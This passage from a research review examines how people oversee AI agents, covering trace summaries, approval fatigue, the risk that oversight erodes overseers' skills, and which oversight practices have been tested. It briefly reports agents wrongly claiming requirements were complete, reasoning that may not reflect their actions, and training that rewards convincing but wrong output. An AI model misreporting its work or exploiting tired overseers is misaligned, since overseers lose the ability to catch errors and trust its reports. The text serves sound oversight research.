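The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished trace. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% when shown a short text linked to evidence, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each type of summary was tested on different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

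When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One thought they "could follow a similar process". But an agent can choose a sensible website, search for the right thing and still copy the wrong number, so approving its process doesn't confirm that it carried out each step correctly. The developers who judged an agent's plan instead of its code made much the same mistake.

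For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that listed requirements and assumptions and linked each one to the relevant part of the trace. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
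| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display improved accuracy by two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that they rejected two fewer correct answers with the new one. The new display saved some time, but it also made people more confident in answers they should have rejected.

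The green ticks next to completed requirements may have contributed to this. The researchers based them on the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly reported it as complete. Any display of a trace is also limited because an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*.

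### Does overseeing make people worse at it?

Mitchell and her co-authors argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that automation takes away the practice people need to step in when it fails. A developer who no longer writes code gradually loses the knowledge needed to review it. Repeated approvals also wear down attention, and each success gives people less reason to look closely at the next step.

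They add that training could make this worse. If developers treat users' approvals as a sign of good work, they reward whatever tired users approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next version of the agent then produces more of these, and people check its work even less. Wen's experiments showed that training on human ratings can make wrong answers harder to recognise, although they didn't involve tired users or loss of skill.

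This position paper reports no experiment of its own. The best evidence in this section for its claim about attention is that Anthropic's testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Differences between the people who had long sessions and those who didn't could explain part of the drop. None of the studies described above followed overseers for months, so they can't show whether people lose skill.

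Dissanayake's participants, however, got better during their session. They learned which of their solutions had failed, whereas someone who approves a bad command may never find out that it was bad. Overseers may therefore get worse mainly when they get no feedback, which would be easier to fix than a decline that always comes with supervising machines.

### Which practices have been tested?

The findings favour several practices, but researchers have tested only some of them on people overseeing agents.

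| Practice | Tested? |
| --- | --- |
| List the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements | Yes, with 12 people: faster, but no more errors caught |
| Summarise the combined effect of an action | Yes, with 80 people: promising but uncertain |
| Let users set rules in advance | Yes, with 113 people: fewer prompts, weaker protection |
| Screen commands automatically | Yes, by the company selling it: many more dangerous commands caught |
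| Write targeted tests for each requirement | Only observed, not assigned |
| Ask for approval only before irreversible actions | No |
| Plant known errors to check overseers' attention | Used to measure people, not to improve them |

Among the practices that nobody has properly tried, writing targeted tests has the strongest case. But the people who wrote good tests in Dissanayake's study may have been better programmers who would have found the defects anyway. An experiment could settle this by requiring half the participants to write one test for each requirement before handing in their code. It would also need to count how often people mistakenly changed code that was already right.

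Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work and giving overseers who miss them a break or more training. This would provide the feedback that approvals normally lack. It would take a while to learn much about one person, though, because someone who catches 14 of 20 planted errors could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 48% to 86%. The method is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could use the results for other purposes.

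People would have far fewer decisions to make if they approved only irreversible actions. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions would need approval about eight times. Some engineers already work roughly this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes one engineer who lets Claude Code run freely but reads its comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and another who approves each action when Claude Code works on live infrastructure.

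Asking for approval less often is unlikely to be enough. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands, and Yan's participants approved most of the excessive actions despite seeing fewer prompts. The request also has to show what the action would do. In the invoice example, the agent would ask at the right moment, before sending the file, because copying the rows into it could be undone but sending it could not. But the user could decide well only if the prompt also showed where the contents of report.csv had come from.
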